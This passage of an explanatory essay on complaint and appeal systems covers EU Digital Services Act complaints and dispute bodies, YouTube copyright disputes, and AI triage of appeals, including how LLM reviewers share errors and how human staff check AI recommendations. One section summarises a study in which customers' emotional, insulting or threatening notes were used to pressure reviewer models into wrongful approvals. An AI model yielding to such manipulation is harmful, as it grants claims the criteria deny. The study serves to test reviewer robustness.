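Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) lets people complain to a platform for free if it restricted their post or account, or if it left up a post they reported. They have at least six months to do so. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which the platform can't leave to software alone.

Users contested 165 million decisions in the act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). If a person had spent one minute on each complaint, platforms would have needed about 690 full-time staff in total, or about 6,900 at ten minutes each. The act sets no minimum review time, so an employee might satisfy it by approving the software's answer after a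 glance, much like the insurance doctors who allegedly signed denials in batches.

As with the Medicare appeals, the 30% reversal rate doesn't show how many of the original decisions were wrong. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that the figure also combines all platforms, so nobody can use it to check any single one. The paper proposes that platforms re-decide complaints they had granted, which would show how often they had restored a post that should have been removed.

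### When a platform may stop listening

A complaint costs the user a minute or so, so many people whose posts broke the rules have reason to try. The DSA deals with the worst of them through Article 23, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces. A platform must go through these steps:

1. It must establish that someone frequently files complaints that are manifestly unfounded. The act's preamble explains that this means a layperson could see it without any substantive analysis.
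2. It must warn the person.
3. It must assess the case individually. It has to consider at least how many such complaints the person filed, their share of everything the person filed, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.
4. It then suspends the handling of that person's complaints for a "reasonable period". Its terms of service must explain the policy and how long suspensions last.

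The same procedure applies to people who keep reporting posts that are obviously lawful.

The share of hopeless complaints matters because large filers make more mistakes. Suppose a newspaper files 1,000 complaints a year and 20 are hopeless, while a spammer files 20 and all are hopeless. A limit on the number of hopeless complaints would treat them alike, even though only 2% of the newspaper's complaints are hopeless. Article 23 is also more lenient than the US test for credit disputes, which lets a bureau drop a single dispute as frivolous without earlier warning.

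The high bar protects people who are sincere but wrong, such as the store-card holder in the first section. But it also protects anyone who can make a hopeless complaint look arguable, which a chatbot can now do in seconds. Suspension does little to stop someone who can open another account.

It is unclear how often platforms use this power. They must report suspensions for misuse, but the Commission's summary of the first two years gives no total.

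### Outside dispute bodies

Under Article 21, users can take the same decisions to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, without complaining to the platform first. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, according to the Czech regulator CTU's page *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

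The largest set of figures comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), certified the centre in September 2024. The table compares the centre's results with other published rates.

| Channel | Period | Decisions | Share in the user's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaint systems | First two years | 165 million | 30% |
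| Outside bodies, Commission figure | First half of 2025 | More than 1,800 disputes reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including decisions by default | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |

When a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may decide for the user by default. It did so in 72% of its decisions, mostly about suspended accounts. Meta received more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram and supplied the content in fewer than 100. The 88% therefore reflects platforms' failure to send content far more than their mistakes.

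Another certified body, User Rights in Berlin, has the same problem. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026) reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. Two of the paper's five authors work for User Rights, though they reported the lower figure too.

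Among the cases it reviewed, the Appeals Centre sided with users in 63% of disputes about posts that platforms had left up, 52% about removed posts and about 35% about suspended accounts. Platforms largely chose which suspension cases got a review, by sending the content for some and not for others. If they sent it mainly when they expected to win, 35% is lower than the share users would have won had every case been reviewed.

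Users who win by default because a platform ignores their dispute often see no change. At the dispute body User Rights, TikTok ended up handling the content as the body recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta did so in about 13%. A credit bureau has to delete a debt it can't verify, but a platform that loses by default can leave the ban in place. This spares the public some harm, since a banned scammer wins by default as easily as anyone else, but it also leaves thousands of people who may have been wrongly banned with a decision that has no effect.

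Appeals to outside dispute bodies are slow for time-sensitive posts. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average. *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper from the ODS Network, the dispute bodies' association, describes a platform that removed a post about an election candidate five days before the vote and restored it two days after. The platform then refused to take part in the dispute because the restriction had expired. The ODS Network argues that accepting such refusals would encourage platforms to use short restrictions that nobody can contest.

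Platforms also refuse disputes by classifying a ban as a response to the user's "behaviour" instead of their posts. That is fair when someone spreads malware or logs in from a blocked device. The association objects when a platform applies the label to a suspension that followed several rule-breaking posts.

### Who pays for an outside dispute

The platform pays the dispute body's fee whatever the outcome, and the fee can't exceed the body's costs. Users pay nothing or a nominal charge, and a user who loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless the body finds that they "manifestly acted in bad faith", according to the text of Article 21 that Prighter reproduces.

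At its launch, the Appeals Centre planned to charge platforms €100 per dispute and users €5, refundable if they won, according to The European Correspondent's *Online moderation*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Navigating disputes with ease* explained that the €5 was meant to prevent abuse. The centre has since dropped the charge. It had nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but it also began covering Instagram and suspended accounts in between, so the rise can't be attributed to dropping the charge.

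Before the act passed, a critic on Verfassungsblog (2022) compared the user's position to "playing roulette with free chips". The numbers so far are small. The Appeals Centre received about 24,000 disputes in a year, while platforms internally rejected roughly 58 million complaints a year. But platforms have reason to worry about growth. If 1% of the 115 million complaints that failed in the first two years had gone to an outside body at €100 each, the bill would have been €115 million.

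The same critic warned that dispute bodies funded by fees have a built-in bias. Users choose the body, so one with a reputation for siding with them could attract more cases. Its incentives are still better than those of the Dutch agents, who earned money only when an appeal succeeded, because a dispute body earns its fee even when the user loses. The Appeals Centre upheld 41% of the decisions it actually reviewed, which makes a strong bias towards users seem unlikely.

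The payment rule does more damage to the platform's incentives. The ODS Network holds that the fee is due even when the platform sends nothing or restores the post halfway through. A platform that sends the content therefore spends staff time, saves no money and may receive a reasoned decision against it. Staying silent costs less, and the bodies can't charge extra for silence because their fees can't exceed their costs. A platform can avoid the fee only by getting the decision right before the user turns to an outside body. That is a useful incentive, but €100 is a weak one while few users know that the bodies exist. The network complains that one platform puts the information behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU".

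An industry group whose members include Google, Meta and TikTok warned in December 2025 that the EU's system for settling content disputes was at risk of abuse and escalating costs, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025). The ODS Network sees no concerning patterns so far. Both sides have money at stake, and neither has published a count of disputes brought in bad faith.

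The best available evidence concerns organisations that file in bulk. Three civil society groups sent the Appeals Centre more than 1,000 disputes about alleged hate speech that it could review, and won 68% of them, slightly above the 63% for all disputes about posts left up. Bulk filing was associated with weak cases among the Dutch agents but not among these groups, perhaps because they earn nothing from a win and know the subject well. Duplicate disputes are a better-founded worry. A user can bring the same dispute to several bodies, each of which may charge the platform, and only the platform can see the duplication.

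### YouTube's rising stakes

YouTube's copyright system handles even more decisions than the systems above and discourages weak appeals in a different way. The Appeals Centre doesn't accept copyright disputes.

Record labels, film studios and other large rights holders give YouTube reference copies of their works. YouTube's Content ID software scans every upload for matches. Rights holders decide in advance whether to take a matching video's advertising revenue, block the video or just track its audience.

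Suppose a piano teacher uploads a video of herself playing a Chopin nocturne. The piece is long out of copyright, but a publisher has registered the melody and claims her video. She can dispute the claim, appeal if the publisher rejects her dispute, and, if the video is removed, send a *counter-notification*, a legal statement that the removal was a mistake. YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID copyright claims in 2025 (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*).

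| Step | What happens next | Uploader's risk | Claimant's risk | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The claimant's chosen action takes effect | Lost revenue or a blocked video | Almost none | 2.5 billion claims |
| Dispute | The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or request removal | A removal request, which can bring a copyright strike | Silence ends the claim | 12.8 million disputes, 67% resolved for the uploader |
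| Appeal | The claimant has 7 days to release the claim or file a formal removal request | Removal and a strike | Legal liability for a knowingly false request | Uploaders won 75% |
| Counter-notification | YouTube restores the video unless the claimant sues | A lawsuit | The cost of a lawsuit | 10,698 claims, fewer than 1% of which led to a lawsuit |

An uploader with three active strikes can lose the whole channel. During a dispute or appeal, YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue and later pays it to the winner, so neither side can profit from delay as a borrower can from a temporary identity-theft block. The wait still hurts an uploader whose video is blocked. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, any active claim blocks a YouTube Short longer than one minute, whatever action the claimant chose.

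Uploaders' 67% success rate overstates how many claims were wrong. A claim that the rights holder lets expire counts as resolved in the uploader's favor, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*. Someone who uploads a whole album can win if the label misses the deadline. The rule resembles the one for unverified debts, in that the party that made the claim loses if it doesn't respond, and the European dispute bodies have no such rule.

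### Whether a strike deters valid disputes

A strike differs from a filing fee because only losers pay it. If P is the cost of the penalty, an uploader appeals when

q × B > c + (1 − q) × P

Suppose filing an appeal is free, but losing one earns a strike that would cost the piano teacher $100, counting the added risk to her channel. With a 75% chance of winning, she should appeal if the video is worth more than $33 to her. Someone with a 5% chance should appeal only if the video is worth more than $1,900. If the platform instead charged everyone a $25 fee, win or lose, her threshold would still be $33, but the other person's would fall to $500. For people who know their chances, the penalty therefore deters weak appeals much better than the fee, while burdening the teacher equally.

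The strike penalty works worse for people who doubt themselves. If the teacher thinks her chance is only 40%, because the notice looks official and she isn't sure how copyright in old music works, the video must be worth $150 to her before she'll risk the strike. With the fee, it would need to be worth only $63. Anyone who loses gets a strike, so a sincere uploader who misunderstands the law is penalized the same as a pirate. Article 23 spares people like her because it applies only to those who repeatedly file obviously baseless complaints.

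YouTube's figures don't isolate the effect of strikes. Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of Content ID claims in 2025, which could mean that most claims are right, that the threat of a strike deters valid disputes, or that uploaders have little at stake. Rights holders chose to take the advertising revenue on more than 90% of claims, and most home videos earn almost nothing.

Removals through YouTube's public web form suggest that uploaders are much more likely to appeal when more is at stake. Uploaders sent counter-notifications against 9.9% of these removals, about 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID, even though a counter-notification exposes them to a lawsuit. Their video is already down by then, so they have more to gain from appealing. Web-form requests are also more often false, which would raise the rate too. People seem to notice bad claims. In 2024 they disputed 1.13% of the Content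 ID claims that rights holders made by hand and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

The strongest sign that many valid disputes are never filed comes from an experiment in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft whose numbers may change. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) uploaded music to YouTube and compared Content ID's flags with each work's copyright status. Content ID generally recognised the music correctly, but it flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone, often because the rights holder's records were incomplete or unverified. YouTube doesn't ask when a copyright expires, so a claim on an old work lasts until the rights holder withdraws it or an uploader disputes it.

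The researchers chose the test music themselves, so their result does not show that half of all lawful videos receive a claim. Still, YouTube depends on uploaders to find these errors, and very few of them file disputes. The risk of a copyright strike is probably one reason, along with the small sums involved and ignorance of the law.

### False claims

A claimant faces more risk only if the uploader contests the claim. Suppose a dishonest firm makes false claims on 1,000 videos and one in ten uploaders disputes the claim. The firm can release those 100 claims without a penalty and keep collecting revenue from the other 900. Disputes correct individual errors, but the scheme stays profitable unless YouTube notices the pattern and acts on it.

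YouTube guards against false copyright claims mainly by limiting who can use Content ID. Only 7,626 rights holders had access in 2025, and YouTube can withdraw it. Anyone can use the public web form, and YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests sent through it in 2025 to be likely false assertions of ownership. The rate of attempted abuse was more than ten times as high for the web form as for the other copyright tools.

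Restricting access also shuts out honest owners. Independent musicians often have to pay an intermediary to file Content ID claims for them, or search for copies themselves and report each one. In the experiment, Content ID flagged about 90% of major-label music and roughly half of other music.

The last step favours uploaders who persist over uploaders who are right. Fewer than 107 of the 10,698 claims that got that far led to a lawsuit, so nearly all of those uploaders kept their videos online. Some of the videos must have been infringing, because even a rights holder with a strong case won't spend thousands of dollars suing over a video that earns fifty. An uploader who knows this can ignore the threat of a lawsuit, while the piano teacher, who has a better case, may have given up because of it.

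## When AI sorts the appeals

Uploaders and rights holders settle most YouTube disputes with each other, but courts and benefits agencies have to decide each appeal themselves. Several courts and agencies now use AI for part of that work.

### What the software does and what a person still sees

The simplest tools only decide where an appeal goes. France's highest civil and criminal court, the Cour de cassation, has used one since 2020 to help send briefs to the right civil chamber. The US health department plans a chatbot to help people work out which of its four appeal divisions handles their case, according to its *AI to Improve Public Access to the Administrative Appeals Process*. A mistake at this stage usually causes some delay.

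The Administrative Justice Council (2026), which oversees Britain's tribunal system, proposes going further, with software that checks whether a case is eligible, flags missing evidence and suggests a type of hearing, according to the Law Gazette. Flagging missing evidence could prevent wrongful rejections if the appellant finds out in time to send it.

Other tools summarise cases and search files. The US tax agency, which lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, is giving its Office of Appeals AI agents that do this, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). JD Supra's *IRS to Implement New AI Programs in Review Processes* adds that people will still make the final decisions. British immigration judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to prepare hearings and write decisions, but not to analyse evidence, as Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration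 tribunals* reports. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada has a stricter policy, and its members don't use AI to make decisions at all, according to its page *The Social Security Tribunal's use of AI*.

Summarising is hard to separate from analysing. If a summary of the nurse's file leaves out the birth date that doesn't match hers, the judge may never learn of her best evidence.

In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was about to go beyond summaries and start using a Google tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. A state employee called a referee holds the hearing over Zoom. Software transcribes it, compares it with earlier cases and the law, and recommends a decision, which the referee checks, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*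 reports that the AI takes about five minutes and the referee's check another 10 to 30. A ruling without AI takes between ten minutes and several hours, so the tool should speed up complex cases and slow down the simplest ones. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. The agency's director says both problems are fixed.

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, the STJ, uses AI on a much larger scale. It issued 424,079 final decisions in the first half of 2026, according to Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta (2026), in *Panorama Tribunais Superiores*. Each of its 33 judges' offices issued nearly 13,000 on average, or about 100 per working day. The court's own AI system helped draft 261,117 decisions between February 2025 and June 2026. Offices that used it for at least a quarter of their drafts issued about 25% more decisions in early 2026 than in early 2024,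 though some of that increase may have other causes.

In June 2026 the court also completed a tool for checking whether appeals are admissible. According to the law firm BMA, the tool is meant to predict the grounds on which an appeal will fail. The court's president can turn appeals away at this stage, and according to a commentary on the legal site Migalhas, a panel of judges hears challenges to those decisions.

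Lawyers will soon have to submit a form with each appeal, which AI will use to sort appeals and group similar ones. Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta (2026), in *STJ regulamenta a exigência de apresentação de resumo estruturado*, describe separate fields for the facts, the legal grounds, the requests and the precedents, each with a recommended limit of 3,000 characters. During the first 90 days, a lawyer who leaves out the form will get a warning. After that, the lawyer will have ten days to correct the filing. People whom the law allows to file without a lawyer are exempt, which spares them a formality but gives the software less orderly information about their cases.

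All of these bodies officially leave the final decision to a person. Credit bureaus have gone further by discarding suspect letters unread. EU law bars online platforms from deciding complaints by software alone.

### One score and two thresholds

Triage software typically scores each appeal on its estimated chance of being valid. The operator sets two thresholds. The software rejects appeals that score below the lower one and grants those that reach the upper one, and staff read the rest.

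Suppose 100,000 appeals arrive and 12,000 of them are valid. Suppose also that the scores are accurate on average, so about 9% of the appeals with a score of 9% are valid.

| Score | Appeals | Valid appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 50,000 | 700 |
| 5% to 8% | 16,000 | 1,040 |
| 8% to 10% | 4,000 | 360 |
| 10% to 50% | 22,000 | 3,600 |
| 50% to 80% | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| 80% or more | 4,000 | 3,700 |

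The next table shows what happens under three pairs of thresholds if staff correctly decide every appeal they read.

| Reject below | Grant from | Rejected unread | Wrongful rejections | Read by staff | Granted unread | Wrongful corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 70,000 | 2,100 | 26,000 | 4,000 | 300 |
| 5% | 80% | 50,000 | 700 | 46,000 | 4,000 | 300 |
| 8% | 50% | 66,000 | 1,740 | 26,000 | 8,000 | 1,700 |

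Lowering the rejection threshold from 10% to 5% prevents 1,400 wrongful rejections, but staff must read 20,000 more appeals, or about 14 for each wrongful rejection prevented. If the office has no extra staff, it can lower the threshold only by granting more appeals unread. In the last row, it does this while staff read 26,000 appeals, as in the first row. This prevents 360 wrongful rejections but causes 1,400 more wrongful corrections.

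The best thresholds depend on what each error costs. If p is an appeal's score and H is the harm of a wrongful rejection, rejecting the appeal unread does harm of p × H on average. Reading it costs r, so staff should read it when

p × H > r

If reading an appeal costs $20 and a wrongful rejection costs the person $400, the lower threshold should be 5%. And if a wrongful correction costs $100, the software should grant an appeal unread once the chance that the appeal is bad falls below 20%, so the upper threshold should be 80%.

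But the office usually doesn't bear the $400 loss. If a wrongful rejection costs it only $40 in follow-up calls, the formula gives a lower threshold of 50%. The software would then minimise the office's own costs by rejecting 92,000 appeals, 5,700 of them valid.

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) tested letting answers to legal questions skip expert review if they had full marks for correctness and a relevance score of at least 0.80 or 0.85. This saved up to 50% of the experts' time on a private set of questions and up to 30% on a public one. An office that wants such savings also needs to know how many of the items that skip review are wrong.

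### Why a second system can repeat the first one's mistakes

An appeals reviewer has to do well on the cases the original system got wrong, and its average accuracy can hide poor performance on them. Suppose the original system and the reviewer are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the reviewer repeats 10 of every 100 original errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 8.2%, of cases. The reviewer then repeats 82 of every 100 original errors, even though it is right in 90% of cases overall.

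A less accurate reviewer can therefore correct more errors if its mistakes are independent. One that is wrong 20% of the time would repeat only 20 of the 100 errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a related 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

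Language models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those figures probably overstate the models' shared flaws, because sensible forecasters will all miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests something closer to triage. It compared models built for scoring with general language models that graded the same texts. The maker of one scoring model had warned that it might read instructions too literally. Even with instructions to avoid this, the general models repeated nearly all of that scoring model's confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders, which the study couldn't separate from the models' own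 tendencies.

This weakens the popular safeguard of running two models and trusting them when they agree. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that even the best setups misclassified many patient messages. It suggests that future systems might settle low-risk messages automatically when models agree, but only under audit, and should send disagreements to people. Audits are essential because two models with the same blind spot will agree on the wrong answer.

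Reviewers can also share errors because they use the same data. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), AI judges checked whether documents were up to date. When given an incomplete record, they missed errors they had caught from the texts alone. After three of the judges were warned about the record, they again caught most of those errors, but their false alarms also returned to about the earlier level. The judges seemed to switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two item by item.

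An appeals reviewer that reads the same credit file as the lender's software has the same problem. It needs evidence that the first system lacked, such as a letter from the hospital. Nevada's tool is better placed because it works from a hearing where both sides present evidence.

### How well language models judge claims

Language models are good at applying legal rules. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an experiment in which US federal judges had favoured sympathetic defendants, though sympathy was legally irrelevant, and given precedent less weight than law students did. GPT-4o behaved more like the students. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used the newer GPT-5 to repeat a study of judges. The model reached the legally correct outcome in every case, compared with 52% for the judges.

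The models in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) did much worse on the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. When asked to draft a judgment in the written test, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, though the examiners praised its style. The paper warns of a "false sense of legal correctness". Models have improved a great deal since then, but the result is still a reason to check a ruling's legal basis separately from how well it reads.

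The appellant's wording also matters. If polished prose won appeals, chatbots would help everyone who used them, whether or not their claims were valid. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a customer's wording sways a reviewer model. It used 130 invented requests, such as insurance claims and refunds, that written criteria clearly required the reviewer to deny because each lacked one required item, such as a receipt. The model got the criteria, a sheet of verified facts and a note from the customer that added no facts. Some notes were neutral, while others argued the case, appealed to emotion, or insulted and threatened the reviewer.

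These tactics raised wrongful approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points over the neutral note in any of the nine model settings, and lowered them in several. Polite persistence after a denial won approval at most 1.9% of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest model tested, approved none of the requests, but it had helped select them, which may have made its task easier. The weaker models were less reliable even without pressure. One, with its reasoning mode off, approved 14.4% of the requests that came with a neutral note.

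Style probably matters more when the rules leave room for judgement. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models played jurors in controversial criminal cases. Their early impressions persisted, and a defendant's emotional statement could help or hurt.

The test by Yao and colleagues treats the verified facts as true, but people often appeal because the official record is wrong. The nurse's credit report lists the hospital debt, and the evidence against it is in her letter. A reviewer that trusted only the record would get a perfect score on the test but reject her every time. People may also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. Telling the models that nothing the customer writes is verified helped with most of them but made one reject some requests that the records supported. Someone therefore has to check the nurse's letter with the hospital, which requires a phone call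 or a data link as well as a good model.

### Whether staff check the recommendation

The best experiment on how people use such recommendations comes from a Los Angeles court. Debt buyers there seek judgments against people, most of whom never reply to the lawsuit, so usually nobody argues the other side. Court attorneys check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes.

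Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave the task to 66 law students, who each reviewed 12 cases with up to ten minutes per case. A random half-day group worked alone, and the others had an AI assistant that marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the relevant lines from the file. On the average requirement, the assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 13 seconds (26%) faster. The gains were largest where the answer was deep in the documents. Accuracy on whether the debt was too old to sue over rose from 78% to 88%.

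The assisted students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. Their review improved on the software's own accuracy by only one to three points on six of the seven requirements, and reduced it by two points on the other. The study's conditions were generous, since the students had 80 minutes of training and more than twice the court's usual time per case.

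Staff may grow less careful over months of seeing mostly correct recommendations. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." If Nevada's tool is right 90% of the time, as its contract requires, and referees catch 60% of its mistakes, then 100 of every 1,000 draft rulings would be wrong and 40 of those would reach people.

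The contract counts a ruling as a success if state workers judge it correct. Testing the tool on old appeals is sound, because people decided those cases without it. Once the tool is in use, the measure becomes circular, because a referee who has stopped checking will judge almost every draft correct. An office could instead include drafts with known errors and count how many its staff catch.

People could also judge specific points before they see the software's conclusion. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) used cases that human reviewers had scored on ten aspects. AI scores alone ranked a case that ended in a yes above one that ended in a no 67% to 81% of the time. The figure was 86% to 88% for all ten human scores, and 87% to 90% for AI scores plus two well-chosen human ones. Two judgements take less time than ten, and a person can't provide them by clicking "approve".

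A reviewer also needs the power to overrule the AI. In October 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised an aged-care assessment tool whose results assessors can't change even when they think them clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

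### What a random audit reveals

In the first row of the threshold table, the software rejects 70,000 of 100,000 appeals before anyone reads them, so the office doesn't know that 2,100 of those are valid. It could estimate the number by drawing 700 of the rejected appeals at random and giving each a full review.

Suppose the reviewers find 21 valid appeals. That is 3% of the sample, which suggests about 2,100 wrongful rejections among the 70,000. Another sample would have given a slightly different number, so the estimate needs a margin of error:

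1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 700) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

The 95% range is therefore 1.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 1,200 to 3,000 wrongful rejections. At half an hour per appeal, the audit takes 350 hours, about nine weeks of one person's time. Reviewing four times as many appeals would halve the margin of error.

The reversal rate doesn't reflect any of this. In the example, the software grants 4,000 appeals and staff grant 6,200, so the reversal rate is 10.2%. It would still be 10.2% if all 70,000 rejected appeals had been worthless, because wrongful and correct rejections both count as lost appeals.

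An audit can also show where to add staff review. In this example, about 500 of the 700 sampled appeals would have scores below 5%, and about seven of those would be valid. The other 200, with scores from 5% to 10%, would include about 14 valid ones. The office should start by having staff read appeals in the 5% to 10% range, which contains two-thirds of the errors.

Even if the average is 3%, the rate can be much worse for some people. Suppose 70 of the sampled appeals came from people writing in a second language, and five of those were valid. That would be 7%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 1% to 13%. The office would need a larger sample from that group before drawing conclusions.

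The reviewers shouldn't see the software's score, or they may defer to it. They also need evidence from outside the file, as they would in an audit of credit disputes. The Los Angeles researchers ran a simpler audit in which three law students independently checked each of 188 granted judgments using only the court files. They found that 4% had major defects that should have blocked the judgment, and estimated that Los Angeles alone may have over a thousand wrongful judgments a year.

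### Whether the gains are worth the errors

The best argument for AI triage is how long people wait without it. Britain's immigration tribunal received 32,000 appeals in the last quarter of 2025 and closed 14,000. It had 139,000 open cases, and an average appeal took 58 weeks, according to the immigration law service EIN. Someone with a valid appeal may lose a job or a home before the tribunal decides in their favour.

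In the invented example, an office that could read 26,000 appeals and picked them at random would reach 3,120 valid ones. With triage, the same staff corrects 9,900, more than three times as many. The software wrongly rejects the valid appeals of 2,100 people, which is a real harm, but without triage about 8,900 people with valid appeals would still be waiting.

Triage can also make outcomes more consistent. The judges in *Silicon Formalism* followed the law about half the time, so a litigant's result depended heavily on luck. In May 2026, the STJ's technology committee discussed how to group identical cases automatically so that they don't go to different judges. Staff who no longer read hopeless appeals can also spend longer on difficult ones, unless managers cut staff instead.

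The best argument against letting AI sort appeals is that the same people may bear its errors repeatedly. A tired clerk makes scattered mistakes, so someone who appeals again may get a better reader. Software that misjudges an unusual family situation or a badly scanned letter will probably do so each time. People whose records are messy or who write poorly were often more likely to suffer the original error too. The office refuses their appeals without anyone reading them, which saves it money, and it also chose the threshold for refusal.

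That objection is weaker where software grants appeals or decides which ones staff read first, since a person still reads any appeal that might be refused. An office could keep most of the gains by moving low-scoring appeals to the back of the queue and never rejecting one unread. But if appeals keep arriving faster than staff can read them, the ones at the back are never read. The people who filed them would be better off with a prompt refusal that gives a reason and lets them ask for a human reader, as long as the office has enough staff to read the appeals of those who ask.

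## Which design tools deter abuse without deterring valid appeals

Triage software sorts appeals that people have already filed. Most other design tools change who files, or what a filer gains while waiting. A tool is worth having if it costs a person gaming the channel much more than it costs a person who was wronged. The filing rule shows where such a difference can come from. With the gain from provisional relief (D) and the penalty for losing (P) both included, a person appeals when

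q × B + D > c + (1 − q) × P

The gain from winning an appeal, B, is often the same for valid and false claims. Clearing a $1,900 debt from a credit report helps a nurse who never owed it about as much as it helps a man who does. Fees, long forms and identity checks usually raise the filing cost, c, for both of them. The nurse's advantage is a higher chance of success, q, which she has only if somebody checks the claim properly.

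In the table, "valid appeals lost" covers those that the decider rejects and those that people never file, because the error survives either way.

| Tool | Case that shows it | Valid appeals lost | Wrongful corrections | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Dutch agents who charge about €350 | More | Fewer | People with small claims or no spare cash |
| Refundable deposit | Appeals Centre Europe's former €5 charge | Slightly more | Fewer, if review is accurate | People with no spare cash |
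| Effort and paperwork | The CFPB's three pages of notices | More | About the same if software files | People short of time, schooling or help |
| Identity checks | The CFPB's login codes | Slightly more | Fewer only where someone files in another person's name | People without a mobile phone |
| Evidence requirements | Equifax's unpublished document rules | Many more if the rules are secret | Fewer | People whose proof sits with another company |
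| Original decider first | The CFPB's 45-day wait | More, through delay | About the same | People who need a quick answer |
| Limits on repeat filers | Equifax's presumption after two disputes | More, if nobody read the first appeal | Fewer | People who got a bad first answer |
| Penalty for losing | YouTube's copyright strikes | More | Fewer | Honest people unsure of the rules |
| Limits on intermediaries' pay | The Dutch cut in cost awards | Probably a few more | Fewer | People who would file only through an agent |
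| Conditions on provisional relief | YouTube holding disputed revenue | About the same | Fewer | Uploaders who need the money at once |
| Independent review | Automatic second review in Medicare Advantage | Fewer | About the same | Nobody who files a first appeal |

### Fees and deposits

A flat fee costs every filer the same, while a deposit refunded to winners costs less on average the more likely the filer is to win. In the first section's example, a $2 filing cost made even bad appeals worth filing. Adding a $25 fee or deposit makes them unprofitable again. The fee costs the 10,000 wronged people $250,000 in total, while the deposit costs them $50,000, all of it from the 2,000 whose valid appeals fail.

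The deposit still shuts out anyone who doesn't have $25 to spare this week, and how well it deters false claims depends on how accurate the review is. If a credit bureau deleted half of all disputed debts because furnishers didn't reply, a liar would get the deposit back half the time. The company that made the decision shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, because it would then earn $25 for each valid appeal it wrongly rejected.

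From July 2013, Britain charged workers a flat fee of £390 or £1,200, depending on the type of claim, to take an employer to an employment tribunal, partly to deter weak claims. Claims fell by about two-thirds and stayed low. If the fees had mostly deterred weak claims, the remaining ones should have succeeded more often, but they succeeded less often. The lower success rate may be partly because, from 2014, workers also had to contact a conciliation service before filing, which may have settled some strong claims early.

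The UK Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees in 2017. It reasoned that nobody sensible would pay £390 to pursue a £500 claim without being almost certain of winning and getting the fee back. A worker who files only when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss would need a 78% chance of winning if the fee were never refunded, and 44% if the employer reliably refunded it after a win.

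The same tribunals have a more targeted tool. If a judge thinks an argument has little reasonable prospect of success, the judge can require the claimant to pay a deposit of up to £1,000 before pursuing it, after asking what the claimant can afford. Most claimants never pay anything. A judge does have to take a preliminary look at the case, but under Shavell's model doubtful appeals should get one anyway.

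### Effort as a filter

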